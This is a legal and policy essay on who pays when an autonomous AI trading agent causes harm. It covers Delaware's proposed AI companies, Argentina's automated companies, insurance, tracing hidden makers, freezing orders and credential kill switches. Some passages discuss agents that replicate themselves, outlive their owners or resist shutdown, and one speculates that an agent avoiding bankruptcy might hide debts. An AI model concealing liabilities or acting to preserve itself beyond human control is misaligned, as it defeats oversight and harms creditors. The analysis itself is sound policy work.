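This safeguard depends only on the AIC's immediate owner. The English company in version A could not be a member, so it would have to create a Delaware company to own the AIC. If the Delaware company were a corporation, it could survive the English company's dissolution even though nobody was running it. The AIC would still have a member on paper, so it would not end automatically.

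The trial's time limits might eventually stop such a company. Each trial can last at most 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens. The law itself expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The draft does not specify what happens to an AIC that is still trading when the law expires.

During the trial, an AIC may test its service only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. Before dealing with an organisation, the AIC must disclose its member's name, its registration number and the date the trial will end. The test agent could hardly do this on a blockchain market where it does not know who it is trading with. The disclosures would also not help strangers who lose money without dealing with the agent.

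Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and Spotlight Delaware expects this to happen next year. To pass, the bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, opposes it. In October, he asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

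Delaware has a financial interest in the result. It collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". LoPucki's worry about states that compete for registration fees applies here. The Secretary of State would promote AICs, chair the committee that admits them and be able to suspend them.

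### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 as part of a plan to replace the country's 1972 companies law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, the bill would let a company do business entirely through AI agents, without employees, if it put "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a separate type of company that runs on a blockchain, modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

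The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that shareholders would be optional, but the provisions on the blockchain company make little sense for a company with no members. Its members own tokens, and its founding document must explain how the software limits ownership to people with verified identities. The company dissolves if a software change removes those identity checks. An automated company may still need shareholders even if it needs no employees.

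The blockchain company's own assets cover its debts, including compensation for harm its software causes. It must have human administrators, who are personally liable if they cause harm deliberately, abuse their powers or break the law. The Next Web emphasises that a human promoter, who sets the company up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, but outsiders lose this claim once the company is properly registered. Someone harmed by a trading agent a year later would normally have to rely on the company's assets.

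| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's blockchain company |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An AI agent | Software, with human administrators |
| Who owns it | One member, which must be a Delaware organisation during the trial | Token holders whose identities have been checked |
| Who pays for harm | The company, and sometimes the member | The company, and sometimes the administrators |
| What records it keeps | A signed record of every action, with many state files closed to the public | Digital records that the public can verify |
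| What can end it | Losing its member, or an order from the state or a court | Losing access to its software for good, among other grounds |

Dissolving a company that has lost access to its software is sensible, because nobody can supervise an agent they can't reach. But dissolving the company does not recover the money. If the lost software had the only key to the wallet, the person winding up the company would have no way to pay its creditors.

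In June, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Later that month, the government decided to change the bill in response to criticism. The main changes would concern automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, is meant to ensure that identifiable human beings are responsible.

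### A-corps and two-tier companies

The scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. They want to make it easier to identify which AI did something. Software can copy itself, split into several programs or switch to a new model, so a victim may not know which version caused the harm. An A-corp would hold the agent's contracts and property under a name that stays the same when the software changes.

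If the test agent had spread to three servers, for example, its victims could sue the A-corp without proving which copy made the losing trades. They would still have to show that whichever copy made them was acting for the A-corp. That would be difficult if a thief had stolen the software and was running it from another wallet.

A two-tier structure separates the agent from most of the money. A company run by people owns a second company, which the agent runs. The parent company can pay the agent's company in instalments, read its records and replace the agent. Delaware's sandbox would create a version of this structure, because an organisation must own each AIC.

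The same separation can also keep money from victims. Suppose the upper company kept $2.5 million and gave the agent's company $500,000. If the agent still caused $5.0 million of harm, ordinary limited liability would leave its victims with 10 cents on the dollar. With all $3.0 million in one company, they could get 60 cents. A two-tier company therefore protects victims better if the upper company has to pay at least some of the lower company's debts.

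### Why capital matters

A person or company that could cause more harm than it can pay for will take too little care, because it can lose only what it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 article and called it the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose the test agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $5.0 million of harm, and a better control system costing $400,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the system is worth buying. But the agent's company can lose only its $3.0 million, so its expected loss is $300,000 a year. An owner who cares only about profit will not buy the system, even if a court would certainly hold the company liable.

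The company would need at least $4.0 million at stake for the system to pay for itself. With $100,000 at stake, it would spend at most $10,000 a year to avoid the same harm. A liability rule therefore gives the weakest incentives to companies with the least money, and owners can choose to keep a company poor.

Shavell's argument also applies to the decision to run the agent at all. If no control system existed and the agent earned $400,000 a year, its earnings would be less than the expected harm. The owner would still run it, because the company's expected loss would be only $300,000.

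Milei expects AI to produce many small firms because it makes starting a business easier. He offers this as an answer to fears that a few giant companies will dominate. But small firms usually have less money to lose, so more of them would make the judgment-proof problem worse.

### Compulsory capital or insurance

A law could require the test agent's company to have $5.0 million. The owner would then have enough at stake to buy the control system, and the company could pay the victims in full if it still had the money. But if the owner could have earned 8% a year on the extra $2.0 million elsewhere, the requirement would cost $160,000 a year, whether or not the agent ever harmed anyone.

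The money may also disappear when victims need it. A trading agent could lose its own capital on the same night it causes losses to others. Delaware's draft counts an AIC's existing debts, including uncertain ones, but not what it might owe for future accidents. A regulator could use the "sufficient capital" requirement to demand more from riskier companies. It would do better to make companies keep the reserve in an account from which only a court or an independent custodian could release money, and to count that account towards the minimum.

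Compulsory insurance would spread the cost over many companies. In this example, a policy covering harm above $3.0 million would pay up to $2.0 million. At a 10% risk, the insurer would need $200,000 a year to cover expected claims, before its own expenses. If it waived that charge for companies with the better control system, the owner would save $200,000 on insurance and $300,000 in expected losses, which would justify spending $400,000 on the system.

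This works only if the insurer can tell whether the agent is safe. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the owner does, so the owner has no added reason to be careful. A policy that covered every loss in full would make matters worse, because the owner would bear none of the loss. Insurers could reduce this danger by inspecting the agent's records and leaving part of each loss with the insured company.

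| What is available to pay the victims | With the bitcoin | Without the bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| The company's assets alone | 60 cents in the dollar | 42 cents |
| Those assets and $2.0 million of insurance | $1 | 82 cents |
| An insurance policy for the full $5.0 million | $1 | $1 |

These figures leave out legal costs and assume that the victims prove their claims and the insurer pays. Insurers may refuse to cover an agent whose behaviour they can't predict, or exclude the kind of loss it is most likely to cause. A strict insurance requirement would then stop such agents from operating legally. That may be the right result for an agent that could bankrupt thousands of people, but it could also shut out a small business whose agent is harmless.

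Delaware's draft makes insurance optional. Its insurance clause also covers liability connected with being a member, so a company could follow the clause by buying a policy that protects its owner but not people outside the company.

### Prison, bankruptcy and political money

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that an AI may act recklessly because it cannot go to prison. He also thinks an AI would treat bankruptcy as a kind of death and do anything to avoid it. Milei replies that these objections contradict each other, because an AI that fears bankruptcy has more at stake than a human executive and should stay well within the law.

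Milei's reply is plausible for a healthy company but weak for one in trouble. A company about to fail has little left to lose, so a desperate bet can look worthwhile. Suppose the test agent already owes more than its $3.0 million. A risky trade could save the company, but its creditors would bear the extra loss if the trade failed. An agent determined to avoid bankruptcy might make the trade or hide the company's debts. Its behavior would depend on its training and controls, which a new legal form does not change.

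A company can be fined and dissolved, as Milei points out, and people who run ordinary companies cheat too. But a human executive who commits fraud can go to prison even after the company's money is gone. For that threat to work with an automated company, a person must have real authority over it. Making its administrators liable only for deliberate or unlawful acts could encourage them to know as little as possible. A duty to inspect the agent's records would make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

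Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) also warns that AI could use the legal rights of companies to make money and gain political influence. American companies can spend unlimited sums on political advertising if they act independently of candidates. An AI-run company could build up money for decades without paying its owners, then spend it on campaigns for laws that benefit the company.

Delaware's draft limits this danger during the trial. An AIC can act only within its stated purpose, so one that the committee approved to sell software would have no power to fund campaigns, and the member could lose its protection for letting it do so. But any lawful purpose except banking is allowed, and that could include politics. The ban on banking also does not stop an AIC from borrowing or investing. If AICs became permanent, the legislature would need to decide whether to ban political spending by them,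 and how to treat money that reached campaigns through the company's owner.

### Whether the company protects victims or owners

*Responsible AI Agents* (2025), by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, argues that AI agents should not have legal personhood, because humans are responsible for what the agents do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has similarly said that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop, The Next Web reports.

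Supporters of AICs and A-corps can accept most of this. They would make the company a legal person and leave the agent as its manager. When a company uses a laptop to manage its bank account, the company owns the account and the laptop gains no rights.

The more difficult objection is that the owner's limited liability can leave victims worse off. If a known and wealthy person runs an agent in their own name and owes compensation for its mistakes, victims can claim against everything that person owns. But they may be able to claim only against the company if the person moves the agent into an AIC. An AIC helps mainly when it brings in money, records or supervision that would not otherwise exist.

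Supporters can answer that the owner could already use an ordinary LLC, which needs no minimum capital and no record of every action. An AIC offers victims more information than an LLC does, and probably more money. But unless the law requires every business run by an AI agent to use the new form, owners can choose between the two. A careful owner might accept the AIC's requirements in return for stronger protection, while one who wanted to keep little money in the company and few records would choose the LLC.

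### Agents that nobody registers

A maker who wants to stay hidden would not register a company. Having a lawful way to register may keep some businesses from moving offshore, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez hope, but the companies that register will tend to be those whose owners a court could have found anyway.

Exchanges and hosting companies that refused to serve unregistered agents would still need a way to check that a registered company controlled the agent using its name. Otherwise, an agent could copy a respectable company's registration number.

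Joel Leibo and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that a society can divide up the rights and duties of personhood to solve practical problems. An agent whose principal (the person it acted for) is gone could receive a limited legal status by default, without having to be registered. Courts could then hold the agent responsible without deciding whether it is conscious or giving it the other rights of a person.

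In version B, the victims could sue the test agent itself. A court would have to appoint someone to defend the claim, collect the assets and instruct the companies that serve the agent. If that person obtained the stablecoins and the exchange balance, the victims could receive up to 42 cents in the dollar. This is better than having no defendant, but the agent's legal status would not add money or reveal the bitcoin key.

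The law would also have to define when a principal counts as gone. The maker in version B may be alive and waiting to collect the profits. If the new status let victims claim only against the agent's own assets, the maker would gain limited liability without registering a company, providing any capital or giving a name. The status should therefore leave the maker fully liable if anyone finds them later, and should not let them recover money from the agent until its victims have been paid.

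## How often there is really no one behind the agent

Bounties for capturing agents, or a default legal status for them, are worth creating only if some AI agents have nobody behind them. If investigators can nearly always find a person, lawmakers mostly need better ways to make that person pay. Nobody has counted ownerless agents, so the best evidence comes from the few agents that have controlled real money in public.

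Many agents with money belong to ordinary customers. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all launched AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). A Robinhood agent trades from a separate account that the customer funds, and a Coinbase agent can have limits on its capital and trade size. Finder found that all five companies' terms put the risk of a bad decision on the customer. Those terms don't bind a stranger whom the agent harms, but the stranger has somebody to sue, because the company knows whose account it is.

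### A $250,000 mistake and a theft

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to make $1 million. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. Two days later, someone on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent that person all of its roughly 52 million tokens.

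The best estimate of the tokens' value when they were transferred is $250,000, a figure from the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog that matches the agent's own post that day. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the transfer at $441,000, but ForkLog reports almost the same figure as the tokens' value after their price later rose. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, because selling so many at once drove the price down.

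Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent had crashed because a software tool's name was longer than 200 characters, and it did nothing for over six hours until he noticed and restarted it. The restart wiped its record of the strangers' gift. The agent then bought about $300 of tokens, checked its balance and treated everything in the wallet as the new purchase. Anyone with a claim over the agent's conduct could have sued Pash, who had funded the wallet, run the software and announced the experiment publicly.

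The people behind AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, were harder to identify. On 18 March 2025 it sent about 55 ether, worth just over $100,000, to a thief. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* reports that the attacker allegedly broke into the agent's control panel and queued two fraudulent instructions. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the account's overseer, known as 0rxbt, said the team had paused the control panel, changed servers and moved the keys. A claimant would have had to find out who 0rxbt was, but people plainly controlled the wallet.

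AIXBT also shows that an agent loses protection against theft when its people leave. If nobody had moved the keys, the thief might have come back the next night. An ownerless agent with $3.0 million would attract many attempted thefts, so it might not keep the money for long. A thief who also took over the agent would become its operator, and victims of its later trades would again have a person to look for.

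### Agents advertised as needing no one

Sigil Wen's automaton is free software for running an agent that pays its own bills. Wen defines an automaton as a self-improving, self-replicating agent with "No human operator required", and writes that one that cannot pay "stops existing".

The same page carries an update from Wen about buying more servers for the agents. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that the agents used up server credits within minutes each time he loaded another $1,000, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He also said that thousands of automatons were checking for software updates, which suggests that many copies were running but not that any made a profit. Wen was vague about which ways of earning money worked because, he said, successful agents would keep their methods secret. That may be true, but it means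 outsiders have no accounts to check.

The best-documented attempt is OpenLife, an experiment by researchers in Japan (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). Six agents each started with $600 and had to earn enough to keep running, but none did. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first income any of the six had earned outside a task the researchers assigned.

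A blog in the agent's name, samiopenlife, reports higher earnings of $50 in 79 days, against $2,370 spent. The two sources may count different things as income. Even $50 would have covered less than two days of sami's costs, which averaged $30 a day.

People did much more than pay. The researchers created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and could halt any agent. They also removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation, and the agents became much more active afterwards, though other changes may have contributed. In *Day 6*, the agent's account, sami openlife, announces a job at a company called Their Inc. Masumori lists the same company as an affiliation, so the job hardly shows that strangers wanted to hire the agent.

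The story changed as it spread. In Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, five agents die out and sami survives. Masumori and colleagues' account ends in mid-June. Up to then, nobody had abandoned sami and the allowance was keeping it going, though it may have earned more since.

The nearest public example to version B is an agent called Kai, which had much less money. According to *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), a friend who wants to stay anonymous gave Kai a server and about $10 in SOL on 2 February 2026. Twelve days later it had earned nothing. Readers cannot identify the friend or check that software wrote the post. But Kai runs on Anthropic's Claude and a rented server, so at least one company may have the friend's payment details.

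| Agent | Who launched or ran it | Who kept it going | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Nik Pash | Pash, who restarted it after a crash | Pash |
| AIXBT | 0rxbt and a team | The team, which moved its keys after the theft | The team, once someone learned their names |
| Automatons | Users of Wen's software | Wen, who paid for servers | The user who launched the copy, and perhaps Wen |
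| OpenLife's six agents | Named researchers | The researchers, who paid an allowance | The researchers or their employers |
| Kai | An anonymous friend | The friend, who supplied the server | The friend, if a supplier revealed the name |

Truth Terminal fits the same pattern, since its maker manages its wallet. In all these cases, somebody launched the agent and somebody supplied what it needed.

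### What the industry's totals measure

Promoters sometimes use much larger numbers to suggest that agents already support themselves. BlockEden.xyz's *When AI Agents Own Assets* repeats figures from Virtuals Protocol, the platform AIXBT runs on, which claimed that more than 18,000 agents had produced $479 million of "Agentic GDP" and completed 1.77 million paid jobs. BlockEden.xyz sells services to developers of such agents.

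The total averages about $26,600 per agent, but it doesn't show what the agents spent, how much went to their owners or whether a few of them earned nearly all of it. It also doesn't show how many agents have no owner. The article's count of 165 million payments in one quarter through x402, a system for automated payments, is similarly limited because one program can make thousands of payments a day, and some of them may go to another wallet with the same owner.

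BlockEden.xyz also describes a trading agent that loses $40,000 of a user's money and then tells the user it has no corporate parent. The article gives no name, date or transaction, so the story reads more like an illustration than a documented case.

### Paying, repairing and copying

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to operate without a sponsor. Its expected income must at least equal its costs for the AI model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It must also survive losing its server, which means starting new copies faster than other people shut them down. An agent that starts two copies a day while hosting companies remove three will eventually disappear, no matter how much money it has.

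Qu and colleagues conclude that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, though they expect one before long. They cite a developer who said on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also report that some models cost about $1 an hour to run. That is $168 a week, so an agent using one of these models might roughly break even on the same income. But the developer's claim covers only one week, and websites could stop paying for mass-produced posts.

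The test agent could keep running more easily than an agent that has to earn its own running costs, because it starts with a lot of money. If it cost $100,000 a year to run, its $0.9 million in bitcoin alone would last nine years without any income, provided that it didn't lose the money trading. The lack of self-funding agents today is therefore weak evidence that an agent left with a dissolved company's money couldn't keep running.

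Repairs may be a bigger obstacle. Lobstar Wilde stopped because of an overlong name, and the OpenLife agents ran into phone checks and other sign-up barriers designed for humans. One OpenLife agent also ran a command using a password-like key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. A second program could restart a crashed agent automatically, but if a supplier changes its identity checks, restarting the agent may not fix the problem.

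The evidence on whether AI models can copy themselves is changing quickly. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models and found that they were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to keep access to it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. An agent that could do this would depend less on the hosting companies that can now identify or stop it.

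### Following the money back to a person

The first payment into an agent's wallet is often the best place to start looking for the agent's maker. A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it money before the agent can buy anything. The blockchain permanently records that transfer, and investigators can trace the coins back through earlier addresses, sometimes to an exchange. But the record does not include names, and the sender may be another agent or a stranger, as with most of the tokens in Lobstar Wilde's wallet. If the money passed through a service that mixes many people's coins, the link may be too weak to prove anything.

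An exchange that checked a customer's identity can link an address to a name. It may also have login records and details of a linked bank account. Victims will usually need a court order to get this information, and the name may belong to someone whose documents a criminal stole or rented. Even a genuine customer may only have sold coins to the agent's maker.

Hosting bills link a person to the machine the agent runs on, rather than to the money it holds. The hosting company may know who paid, who logged in and when the server started, and it may be able to preserve the agent's files, which could contain its original instructions. In version A, those records could show which founder still had access after the dissolution. They are less useful if the agent pays in cryptocurrency, rents its server through a reseller or runs inside sealed hardware.

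Using a commercial AI model leaves a similar trail. The agent sends its requests through an account, and the model's developer may have billing details and copies of some requests. The requests could show what the operator told the agent to do, which would help prove negligence. But Qu and colleagues point out that some services sell access to models for cryptocurrency. An agent can also run a downloadable model on its own server, as one of the OpenLife agents did, which leaves no model account to trace.

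Together, these records might identify who launched an agent without settling who is legally responsible for it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical systems can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible. A contractor may have opened the hosting account for a client, or an employee may have used a personal card. A court would still need contracts, messages or witnesses to connect the payment to the maker or operator.

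### How realistic the two versions are

Version A is realistic because companies often dissolve, although none of the agents described here has outlived its company. The founders would be easy to find, because the public register names an English company's directors and usually its shareholders.

Version B has much less support. None of the agents described here had both a large sum of money and a maker whom investigators had tried and failed to find. Kai's friend is anonymous to readers, but a court with access to the suppliers' records might still be able to identify that person. If something like version B happened this year, a person in hiding would be a far more likely explanation than an agent with no human behind it.

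This evidence is seriously biased, however, because Pash, Wen and the OpenLife researchers wanted people to know about their agents. A maker who wanted to avoid tax or steal money would not publicize the agent. The public cases show that fame and apparent independence are poor evidence that an agent has no owner, but they cannot show how many hidden agents exist.

The case for version B would become much stronger if a court-appointed investigator obtained a wealthy agent's payment, exchange, hosting and model records and still found no one behind it. If an agent covered its costs for a year by serving unconnected customers, with audited accounts and no human repairs, that would show that agents can last without a sponsor, but not that their makers are untraceable.

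A regulator could test whether there is always someone behind an agent by randomly sampling wallets known to be run by agents and asking suppliers who was responsible for them. If it checked 300 and found a responsible person every time, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such agents were ownerless. That could still mean almost 180 ownerless agents among the 18,000 that Virtuals Protocol claims, and the sample would miss agents whose wallets weren't known to be run by one.

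## Who can freeze the money or stop the agent

The companies that hold an AI agent's money or run its software can usually act much faster than the people behind it. The founders in version A may have lost the server password, and a hidden maker can ignore a court order, so finding these people is not enough to stop the agent. However, each company controls only one part of the agent, and an order against one does not bind the others.

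### The companies that can act

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do | What would oblige them to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Freeze the balance or pay it to someone else | Move coins in the agent's own wallet | A court order or seizure warrant valid where the exchange is based |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the tokens at an address, and sometimes replace them | Freeze bitcoin | A court order, which for American issuers may have to be made under federal law |
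| Hosting company | Cut off the server or its internet connection | Read a sealed key | An injunction or warrant |
| Model provider | Close the account through which the agent uses the model | Stop an agent that switches to another model | An injunction |
| Anyone with a copy of the key | Move the bitcoin | Get back coins the agent has already spent | An order addressed to that person |

Most of these companies can act without a court order, because their terms usually let them suspend a customer for fraud or abuse. But if the hosting company switched off the test agent and destroyed the only key to $0.9 million in bitcoin, an owner might appear and sue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted agents across a whole network. Even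 a company willing to act may therefore ask for a court order first.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act will soon give stablecoin issuers a clearer duty. They must be able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens, and must do so when they receive a lawful order. The Act defines a lawful order as one made under federal law that identifies the tokens or accounts. An English judge's order does not meet this definition, and an order under a state's own law may not either. An issuer could still choose to comply with such orders, but the test agent's victims would be wise to seek a federal order for the $1.8 million.

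The model provider has limited power to stop the agent. Closing the account may stop the agent from making new decisions, but its open trades would stay open with nothing managing them. Providers could do more in advance by training agents to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest. That might restrain an agent whose owner has disappeared, but someone who downloads a model can often train the refusal out of it.

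### English orders against persons unknown

An English court can freeze a defendant's assets before trial. The claimant must show a good arguable case and a real risk that the defendant will hide or spend the money. The claimant must usually also promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong.

A court can freeze money without knowing the defendant's name. In *Fetch.ai v Persons Unknown* (2021), someone broke into an AI company's accounts at the exchange Binance and sold its cryptocurrency far below the market price, costing the company about $2.6 million. The High Court made a worldwide freezing order against the unknown fraudsters and ordered Binance companies to disclose information about the accounts involved.

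Fraudsters may ignore an English freezing order, but an exchange in England that knows about the order and helps them break it can be in contempt of court. Companies abroad are normally bound only if a local court enforces the order. The test agent uses an American exchange, so the agent's victims would also need help from an American court.

A claimant who gets a freeze can still lose the case. Fabrizio D'Aloia said fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million in stablecoins from him. In 2022, the High Court let him serve the unknown defendants by sending a digital token to their wallets. At trial in 2024, his claim against the Thai exchange Bitkub failed because he could not prove that any of his coins had reached it.

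An AI agent creates a further problem because an injunction must be addressed to a person. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court did not allow a woman to sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver because nobody could find him to serve the claim. Lord Sumption contrasted the driver with squatters, whom a claimant can identify by the land they occupy without knowing their names.

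The test agent's victims could try to follow the squatter cases by suing "whoever controls this wallet". If the hidden maker has a copy of the key, the description fits them, and a message to the wallet might count as service. But if only the agent has the key, the description fits no one, and the exchange could argue there is no defendant for it to help or hinder. It would be safer to describe the defendant as the person who owns the agent or is entitled to its profits, since such a person probably exists.

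The victims must also have a claim strong enough to justify freezing the money, and it is doubtful that they do when their losses are purely financial. A freezing order doesn't put them ahead of other creditors.

American federal courts are stricter about freezing assets before judgment. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets merely because a claimant may later win damages. Victims seeking damages would have to use a state's attachment law, which lets a court secure property before judgment in certain cases, often after the claimant posts a bond. Someone whose coins the agent had taken would have a better chance of an injunction, because they would be claiming those specific coins rather than damages.

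### Forfeiture cases against the property

When a defendant is missing, the US government can sue the property instead. In *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, the coins had come from Silk Road, an illegal online market. Investigators traced them to a hacker whom court papers call only Individual X. The hacker signed the coins over to the government in November 2020, when they were worth about $1 billion. Other people claimed them and lost, and in October 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the last appeal.

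The government could bring that case without publicly naming anyone, but it still needed a person to give it control of the coins. A forfeiture order would give the government title to the test agent's bitcoin but would not move the coins, so the government would be in the same position as the English Crown in version A.

Forfeiture also requires the government to show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, such as fraud or money laundering. An agent that harms strangers through bad trades may not have been part of any crime. Fraud requires a guilty mind, which the law does not attribute to software, so prosecutors in version B would need evidence about a person they had not identified. Their case would be much easier if the agent was trading with stolen money.

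If the government won, victims who lost money as a direct result of the crime could ask the Attorney General for a share of the forfeited money, but they would have no right to receive one.

English police have had a similar power since April 2024. They can ask a magistrates' court to freeze a crypto wallet if they reasonably suspect that its contents are linked to crime, but only if the wallet is run by a business with a sufficient connection to the UK. The power would not cover a wallet the agent runs for itself.

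### Court-appointed receivers

A freezing order only prohibits actions, so it is of limited use when somebody has to pay for a server or move coins. A court can appoint a receiver, often a lawyer or an accountant, to take charge of the property while the dispute continues, and the receiver can make such payments and transfers.

AriseBank was a Texas company whose founders claimed to have raised $600 million by selling a new cryptocurrency. In January 2018, a federal court halted the sale at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission and appointed a receiver, who secured the company's bitcoin and several other cryptocurrencies. That December, the court ordered two AriseBank executives to pay about $2.7 million.

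A receiver would suit an ownerless agent because its money needs active management. The receiver could keep paying the hosting bill, hire engineers and ask the exchange for its records. English judges can appoint a receiver whenever it is "just and convenient", but they would still expect the applicant to have a genuine claim. The receiver's fees would normally come out of the agent's money, leaving less for victims.

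Courts can also appoint receivers on bad evidence. In 2023, the SEC alleged a $50 million fraud by DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency company, and persuaded a federal judge in Utah to freeze its assets and appoint a receiver. The judge later found that the SEC had misled him. He ended the receivership and ordered the SEC to pay about $1.8 million in fees and costs. The owner of an AI agent may not be there to dispute a false accusation, so a judge should probably demand independent evidence of what the agent has done.

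### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. People deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. In August 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the US Treasury's sanctions, barred Americans from dealing with it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The stablecoin issuer Circle promptly froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the listed addresses.

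The pools themselves kept running. They are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. The developers could originally change them, but in 2020 they permanently gave up this power over at least twenty contracts, including the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

Six users sued the Treasury. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court held that the sanctions on these contracts were unlawful. The law allows the President to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner must have some power over it, including the power to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and the North Korean hackers could withdraw their coins even under the sanctions.

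The Treasury had argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts, as an inventor does from a patent. Willett replied that the fees came from separate, optional programs that could be changed, and that the unchangeable contracts paid their creators nothing. The ruling does not cover programs that someone still controls, because their developers could disconnect them. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many decentralised organisations keep some control over their services and so could not rely on the ruling.

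In January 2025, a federal district court in Texas ordered the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash reversed, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). The Treasury lifted them on 21 March and removed more than 100 wallet addresses from its list. It said it had exercised its discretion after reviewing new legal and policy questions, according to The Hacker News' *Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2025).

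OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list but kept one individual on it. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) identifies Roman Semenov as an alleged founder whom OFAC had sanctioned separately. A New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The law firm Willkie (2025) adds that a third founder, Alexey Pertsev, was reportedly appealing a money-laundering conviction in the Netherlands.

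The Tornado Cash ruling gives an AI agent's money less protection than its maker might hope. The ruling concerned the code, not the coins people put into it, and a person can control a wallet that has a private key. The test agent also runs on a server that somebody can switch off. A maker could get closer to Tornado Cash by locking the money in a contract that nobody can change and that releases it only for certain trades. A court could still decide who owned the coins, but nobody could carry out an order to move them except through those trades.

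### Registration and credentials that expire

Court orders usually come after the harm. A registration scheme could instead automatically cut off an agent's access to banks and other businesses when its principal, the person or company it acts for, is gone.

Blycha and colleagues propose such a scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would record each agent as belonging to an identified legal person and refuse any agent whose ownership was unclear. Each agent would carry a digital credential stating whose authority it acted under and what it was allowed to do. Before dealing with an agent, a business's software would check the credential and refuse any act outside its limits.

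The principal could cancel the agent's credential at any time. The credential could also lapse if the agent failed to check in as required, and a change in the principal's legal status, such as a company's dissolution, could trigger cancellation. Any agents that the agent had created would lose their authority too, because their credentials would derive from its credential. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal kill switch". It ends the agent's authority to act, but the software may keep running.

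The expiry date matters because a business that hasn't heard about a cancellation will keep trusting the credential until it expires. If the test agent's credential lasted a week, some businesses might deal with the agent for up to a week after its company dissolved. A one-hour credential would reduce that risk but need 8,760 renewals a year. Reid and colleagues note that constant renewal works poorly for long-running agents.

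Deciding who should renew the credential is harder. If software renews it automatically, it can stay valid after the owner dies, just as the agent can keep running. A human would have to confirm periodically that they were still responsible, perhaps monthly for an agent with $3.0 million and yearly for one that books restaurants.

Hadfield and colleagues emphasize privacy more. In their proposal, an agent would show an identifier like a number plate. It would mean little to a stranger, but the registry could trace it to a legal person. A neutral third party could keep sensitive details until a legal process required their release. Businesses could choose how much to check, depending on the risk. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start the scheme without a new law or public body.

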